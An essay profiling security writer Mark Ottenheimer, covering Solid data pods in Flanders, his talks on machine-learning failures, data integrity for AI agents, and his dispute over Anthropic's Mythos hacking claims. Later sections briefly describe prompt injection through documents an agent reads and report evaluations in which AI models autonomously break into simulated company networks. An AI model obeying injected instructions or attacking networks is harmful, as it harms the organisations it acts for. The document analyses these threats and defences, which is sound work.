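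The signatures help with the ownership problem because the patient can control a record without being able to rewrite it. A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the doctor was right or that the patient has shared everything. For example, a patient who wanted a second prescription for painkillers could leave out the first. People are less reliable about their debts than about whether they like pink couches, so a lender or a doctor will sometimes need a source the person doesn't control.

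### Diplomas in Flanders

The largest public use of Solid is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The regional government set up a public data company, Athumi, which chose Inrupt's server software. Computable, a trade publication, reported that the region was investing 20 million euros and expected the company to break even by 2026. Ottenheimer promoted the project in a May 2025 conference talk, "Flanders Case Study: Citizen Wallets", but he may not have helped build it.

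Diplomas were an early use. The Flemish government keeps a database of them that private recruitment agencies can't consult. Inrupt describes how a job applicant can get round this:

1. The applicant connects her account at the agency to her Citizen Profile, the government's online portal, and can create a pod there.
2. She allows the government to put her diplomas in the pod.
3. She chooses which ones the agency may see, and for how long.
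4. She confirms the agency's access and goes back to its website to finish applying.

The agency gets the diploma from an official source, so it doesn't have to wonder whether a scan is genuine. The applicant's consent may not be entirely free, since she wants the job. One of Schneier's readers foresaw this problem in 2020, warning that companies might support Solid only for customers who gave them full access. As a partial safeguard in Flanders, Athumi's advisory committee and board must approve an organisation before it can ask citizens for data.

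The ODI wrote that Athumi uses Solid to host the data of 6.5 million citizens, which is roughly the whole population of Flanders. That figure is better read as the number of people who could have a pod rather than the number who use one, since Inrupt describes the vault as "accessible to" that many and an applicant may create her pod only when she first needs it.

Athumi's own figures don't show how many people use pods. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), gave 5,332 connected businesses and 913,000 data transactions. In June 2026, *Sovereign Data Spaces*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer, De Vidts and Van Den Brande (2026), gave 13,396 connected organisations and more than 23 million transactions. The company is clearly growing, but it also runs data exchanges between businesses. *Sovereign Data Spaces* does not give a number of pods, which it calls "a powerful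 building block" but "not a silver bullet". The government's citizen-profile app passed a million downloads in 2025, according to Digitaal Vlaanderen, the region's digital agency, partly because people could use it for service vouchers. Many of those people may never have opened a pod.

### Wallets for AI agents

Inrupt has meanwhile changed what it sells. In July 2024 it announced a digital wallet built on Solid. Schneier (2024) explained in *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* that hundreds of wallets already existed but had no common standard. By March 2026 the company's product menu listed both data wallets and "Agentic Wallets", which are for AI agents that act on a person's behalf.

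Berners-Lee's example of such an agent is Charlie, an assistant that reads the pod data its user has approved. Tech Times' *Charlie AI Assistant Puts Users First With Privacy-Focused AI* (2026) reported on his demonstration, in which Charlie recommended running shoes based on the user's exercise habits and preferences. In 2020, Ottenheimer had wanted a similar assistant to learn from his pod exactly which leaf and temperature he meant by "Earl Grey, Hot". In August 2026, Inrupt was still inviting organisations to become "release partners" for Charlie on the page that carries Ottenheimer and Schneier's essay.

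An AI assistant gives ordinary people a better reason to keep a pod than a portable chess game does. It also makes the problem of copies worse, because a useful assistant needs to read a lot. If it sends what it reads to an AI company's servers, the user can withdraw permission later but can't be sure the company has kept no copies.

Elsewhere, Solid's uses are mostly small or experimental. The ODI's examples, none of which is a large social network, include NHS pilots in Greater Manchester that explored how patients could manage access to their medical records, an American system for construction projects, and a volunteer group in Oregon that helps caseworkers share documents for people at risk of homelessness.

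Independent developers are still working on that. ActivityPods combines Solid pods with ActivityPub, the protocol that lets people on separate social networks such as Mastodon follow one another. In *ActivityPods*, Downes (2026) called it "really interesting" in October. A separate project to connect the two standards received a grant that began in March, according to NLnet's *Solid-ActivityPub Interop*. By September 2026, the ODI had also put out a Solid open call for social-good projects to recruit an "inaugural cohort".

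## The blog, the talks and data integrity in AI

Ottenheimer calls flyingpenguin a blog about "the poetry of information security". Its menu lists security, history, poetry, energy, food and sailing. Of the ten recent posts listed on the site in mid-April 2026, four were about the AI company Anthropic and two were about Tesla.

Ottenheimer's tone is combative and jokey. When TechCrunch reported that a hardcoded password let attackers stop an electric car from charging, he compared the discovery to getting free air for his tyres. Around the same time, in January 2019, he wrote about a Los Angeles lawsuit alleging that IBM's weather app secretly tracked users. He opened with Thomas Watson, the IBM chief who supplied punch-card machines to Nazi Germany, and suggested that a company willing to name a data system after Watson needed watching. The history is worth knowing, but it is irrelevant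 to whether the app misled anyone.

According to flyingpenguin's *About* page, Ottenheimer founded the website poetry.org and values poems because they record everyday choices that military history leaves out.

He dates the blog to 22 December 1995. The earliest posts found are from 18 to 22 December 2001, when Ottenheimer (2001) announced that software was replacing "years of hand crafted painstaking manual coding". The archive therefore supports a blog from 2001, and his announcement suggests that he had coded a site by hand for some years before that. The 1995 date is hard to reconcile with his account of the blog's name, because he says he became interested in penguins after Linus Torvalds chose one as the Linux mascot at the start of 1996. He was already running websites under other names, so the date may belong to one of those.

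The index has 1,701 pages of four posts each, or about 6,800 posts, an average of more than five a week since 2001. The pace has varied a lot. In 2016 he wrote that he had once posted daily for six years and was down to one post "every harvest moon if that". In April 2026 he published at least six posts in four days.

### From breaches to machine learning

Ottenheimer's early talks drew on his work as an auditor. In 2009 and 2010 he gave a presentation called "Top 10 Security Breaches" at several events, including the March 2010 RSA Conference, one of the industry's largest. He spoke there again in 2012, on lessons from breach statistics.

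By then he had taken up the subject of "hacking back", which means breaking into an attacker's computers to stop an attack or recover stolen data. This is usually illegal, even for a victim. He spoke about it at three conferences in October 2012, once under the title "How Can I Do It Legally?", and was still discussing it at a law school seminar in October 2023.

His big data talks began the same year. One from July 2012 was titled "Big Data's Fourth V: or Why We'll Never Find the Loch Ness Monster". The first three Vs are usually volume, velocity and variety, and the fourth is veracity, so the joke is probably that collecting more data doesn't make any of it true. He spoke about malicious attacks on data mining and machine learning in September 2013, and about big data at the Black Hat conference in August 2014.

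Ottenheimer was supposed to follow with a book. By October 2014 he was lecturing under the title "Realities of Securing Big Data", and a 2016 speaker biography in *Pwning ML for Fun and Profit* called the book "upcoming". VoiceAmerica, an internet radio network, announced it for spring 2020. In 2026 his site still described it as his next book, and there is no sign that it has come out.

Machine learning became his main subject in 2016. On 3 August he gave a keynote at BSidesLV, a free security conference in Las Vegas (InfoconDB, *Ground Truth Keynote*, 2016). In the slides, *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (2016), he argues that people readily believe machines will outperform them, and that machines then repeat human mistakes faster.

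His main example was Joshua Brown, who died in Florida that May when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. The truck driver remembered seeing the car at the top of a hill. Ottenheimer put the distance at 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at the 65 mph speed limit. The car was doing 74, which leaves a little over nine seconds. A Tesla had stopped from 60 mph in 108 feet in a braking test, so from 74 it would have needed roughly 165 feet, far less than the distance available. But the car didn't brake. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor Brown picked out the white trailer against a bright sky, and the sensor that did detect it misclassified it as an overhead sign.

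Ottenheimer had already seen a problem on 17 April, when he commented on Twitter about a near miss in which Brown admitted he hadn't been watching the road. He wrote that a human detects "far earlier" what the Tesla couldn't see. In the keynote he blamed the gap between what the car had learned to do and what Tesla's marketing led drivers to expect.

He also showed SegNet, a Cambridge University model that labels every pixel of a street scene, doing badly on roads outside Britain. Its developers had reported that it labelled more than 90 percent of pixels correctly.

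He was less fair to Google, which had just published a list of five AI safety problems. He rewrote all five as ways to "avoid cost" and complained that the list left out privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. But one of the five was how to make a system behave well in surroundings unlike its training data, which is the problem SegNet had. Another slide, on how seldom federal investigators examine road deaths, gave 40 investigations for 32,719 deaths as 0.0007 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.12 percent.

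His remedies were mostly about people. He wanted machines to assist human judgment rather than replace it, developers to invite criticism and admit what their systems couldn't do, and an "algowner" to be responsible for each algorithm.

That November, his abstract for *Kiwicon X* (2016), a talk in New Zealand, discussed how easily an attacker could change a model's results. His 2017 talk *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War* used errors from the Cold War to argue that robust data had become more urgent as the risk of catastrophic failure grew.

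In March 2019 he spoke on the subject at the RSA Conference, in a talk called "Top 10 Security Disasters in ML: How Laurel and Yanny Replaced Alice and Bob". Alice and Bob are the names cryptographers give to two people exchanging secret messages. Laurel and Yanny are the words different listeners heard in the same viral recording in 2018. The title suits his argument because a message can arrive secret and unaltered and still leave people disagreeing about what it contains.

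He followed it with "Top Seven AI Breaches" in May 2021 and "Pentesting AI: How to Hunt a Robot" in April 2023. RSA Conference's speaker page lists presentations by him in March 2019 and May 2021. The source for the 2023 talk is his own list. The RSA page omits it, but it also omits his talks from before 2017, so this is little evidence that he didn't give it. According to flyingpenguin, his 2026 appearances have mostly been podcasts for corporate security chiefs, including one in June called "Cybersecurity Has Become a Cult". He also spoke on the "ethical red lines" of AI at the Better World Summit that month.

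### How a false reading becomes a wrong decision

Ottenheimer's main claim about AI is that security people have concentrated on keeping data secret and neglected whether it is correct. He made this point in a blog post from about January 2019 on lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses. A trade article had listed five challenges for lidar makers: size, cost, reliability, range and eye safety. Ottenheimer noticed that the list left out data integrity, since "reliability" meant parts that could survive tough conditions. He acknowledged that the article was partly marketing by a company whose products didn't solve the integrity problem.

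Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that bounces off a car 60 metres ahead returns after 400 nanoseconds. Suppose light from another laser, whether an attacker's or a passing car's, reaches the detector after only 100 nanoseconds.

1. The lidar halves the supposed round trip and records something 15 metres ahead.
2. After several such readings, the car's software labels it an obstacle.
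3. At 30 metres a second, the software calculates, the car will hit the obstacle in half a second.
4. The car brakes as hard as it can, and the driver behind runs into it.

Nobody has stolen any data, and the lidar could be small, cheap, durable, long-range and safe for the eyes. Missing a real obstacle can be worse than detecting one that isn't there, because the car keeps going.

Comparing the lidar with a camera and radar would expose many false readings, but the car then needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever one sensor reports an obstacle, it will stop for obstacles that aren't there, but waiting for all the sensors to agree may repeat Brown's crash, in which one sensor detected the truck and the software discounted the reading.

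Ottenheimer overstates how much security engineers have neglected data integrity. They have long used checksums and digital signatures to detect altered data, and integrity is one of the field's three classic aims. His argument is stronger for data that were already wrong when they were signed, a problem that security teams have often left to others.

### The *IEEE Spectrum* essay

Ottenheimer and Schneier applied this argument to AI agents. *IEEE Spectrum* published their essay in August 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard institute where Schneier is an affiliate. In the version on Schneier on Security, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, they divide integrity into four kinds:

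| Kind | What has to be right | Example of failure | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering the system | A mistaken command that took Facebook offline in 2021 | Signed sensor data, several independent sources |
| Processing | What the system does with the data | A stalled control-room process in the 2003 North American blackout | Mathematical proofs about the software, monitoring |
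| Storage | Data while stored or sent | A corrupted file that halted US flight departures in 2023 | Tamper-evident storage, backups |
| Contextual | Use of the data as people would expect | A smart speaker that turns family talk into advertising profiles | Limits on purpose, rules for sharing |

They also want AI components to prove their identity to one another, and they want barriers between training data and a model's outputs so that one failure doesn't spread. They admit that these controls can slow a system down and that companies often prefer to release products early. They propose reviving an obsolete adjective, "integrous", for systems that have integrity.

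The four kinds help show where something went wrong. But Ottenheimer and Schneier first define integrity as protection from unauthorised changes, then add accuracy, and finally privacy. The smart speaker example is about privacy, since the device may have recorded the family accurately. They also count a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations as a storage failure, although most security people would call it a breach of confidentiality. Widening the definition makes it easier to conclude that integrity matters most. The essay also recommends Solid, the standard behind their employer's products.

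### Correct data, wrong answer

Fairly simple controls would have prevented some of the failures in the essay. A faulty sensor led the Boeing 737 MAX's software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Comparing the sensor's data with that of the plane's other sensor would have revealed the fault, while signing the data would only have proved where the bad reading came from. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers got into the process that packaged the company's software, and customers received a malicious update with a valid signature. They needed a check on how SolarWinds had built the update.

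A model that makes mistakes with accurate data is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent pays a firm's bills. A supplier sends a signed invoice for £1,540, the firm stores it unaltered, and the agent pays £15,400. The signature and storage checks pass. A log would help someone find the mistake afterwards, and a rule that a person must approve payments above £5,000 would prevent it. Ordinary software that compares the payment with the invoice would also prevent it. But if the firm asks the agent whether the supplier is trustworthy, the software has no right answer to compare the agent's answer with.

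Mathematical proof has the same limit. An engineer can prove that payment software will never send more than £5,000 without approval, but can't prove that a language model will read every invoice correctly.

Ottenheimer and Schneier partly recognised this in an earlier essay, *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, writing that training can introduce problems "even with clean data". One reader of Schneier's blog went further, arguing that what goes into a generative model doesn't matter because some of the output will be garbage and the model can't identify which part. Better data can reduce errors, so that argument is too strong, but the reader was right that a clean record of where the data came from doesn't make the answer true.

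Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. A signature doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a real supplier's account. It is safer to separate the part of the system that reads documents from the part that can spend money. Wirken, open-source software for running AI agents, uses separated channels and audit logs. Ottenheimer announced version 0.7.4 on his blog in April 2026, calling it an "agentic switchboard", and answered a reader's comment there. This confirms that he was involved in releasing it, but doesn't show how much of the code he wrote.

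### The argument over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Ottenheimer replied six days later on flyingpenguin with *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the first of a long series of hostile posts.

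He argued that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its alarm. Its announcement mentioned thousands of serious software flaws, but its 244-page technical report had only seven pages on cybersecurity and no count of the flaws. The report also didn't compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs.

His best evidence came from Anthropic's own Firefox test. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 categories of crash that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the browser, and ran 250 trials on the browser's JavaScript engine with the surrounding defences removed. Mythos gained full control in 72.4 percent of the trials, but in 4.4 percent when Anthropic excluded the two most exploitable bugs, which Mozilla had already patched.

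Ottenheimer concluded that Mythos was barely distinguishable from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop does show that Mythos could exploit few kinds of bug in that test, and the headlines should have included it, but an attacker needs only one way in. Sonnet had identified the same two bugs and failed to turn them into working attacks, which Mythos did repeatedly. Ottenheimer dismissed this as "mechanical follow-through", though it is a large part of a hacker's job.

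Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the clearest improvement in that skill. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of hacking tests and put Mythos around 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws, and on this point Ottenheimer's scepticism holds up well. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security start-up AISLE had shown that small, cheap models could recognise some of Anthropic's showcase bugs when pointed at them. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*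 (2026) reported in May that others in security also thought the reaction was overblown.

Ottenheimer got one important fact wrong in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). He originally credited Opus 4.6 with finding a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote to say he had found it with Mythos. Ottenheimer put corrections at the top of the post, but a later sentence still refers to "a bug found by a prior model".

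He argued that the ability was common anyway, because another team had used Opus 4.6 to write a working attack in four hours. That team started from a published description of the flaw, whereas Mythos had to find the flaw first, using software that Carlini had built to direct the search. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that models anyone could download were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. The gap later narrowed, but the institute warned that this didn't predict how soon downloadable models would match Mythos.

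A reader accused Ottenheimer of cherry-picking and cited the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In that evaluation, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ottenheimer answered that the network had no defences and that Mythos had failed to complete a simulation of industrial equipment. The second objection was soon out of date, because a newer version cleared all of the institute's simulations, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

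In December the institute published a much harder test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its simulated company network had been through a security review, and the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

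This doesn't settle how dangerous Mythos was in April, since the model tested is newer and comes from another company. But it undercuts Ottenheimer's reassurance to security chiefs at the time. "You are the environment the model failed against," he told them, meaning a patched and properly configured system. His practical advice, to spend money on faster patching, better monitoring and a full inventory of equipment, has held up much better. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the December test.

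Ottenheimer also attacked an emergency briefing on Mythos, of which his associate Schneier was a contributing author, for repeating Anthropic's figures without mentioning the fall to 4.4 percent. In his June *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), he advised companies to postpone any decision that depended on Anthropic's claims until the company released the report it had promised for July.

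He also objected that Glasswing let a private company, Anthropic, decide who could use a powerful security tool, and that it chose large firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. He called the arrangement a cartel. A sympathetic reader replied that the evidence showed private gatekeeping rather than coordinated control of a market, which seems right. His objection applies even if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic believed, since that would give more reason to ask why the company alone should choose who got it first.
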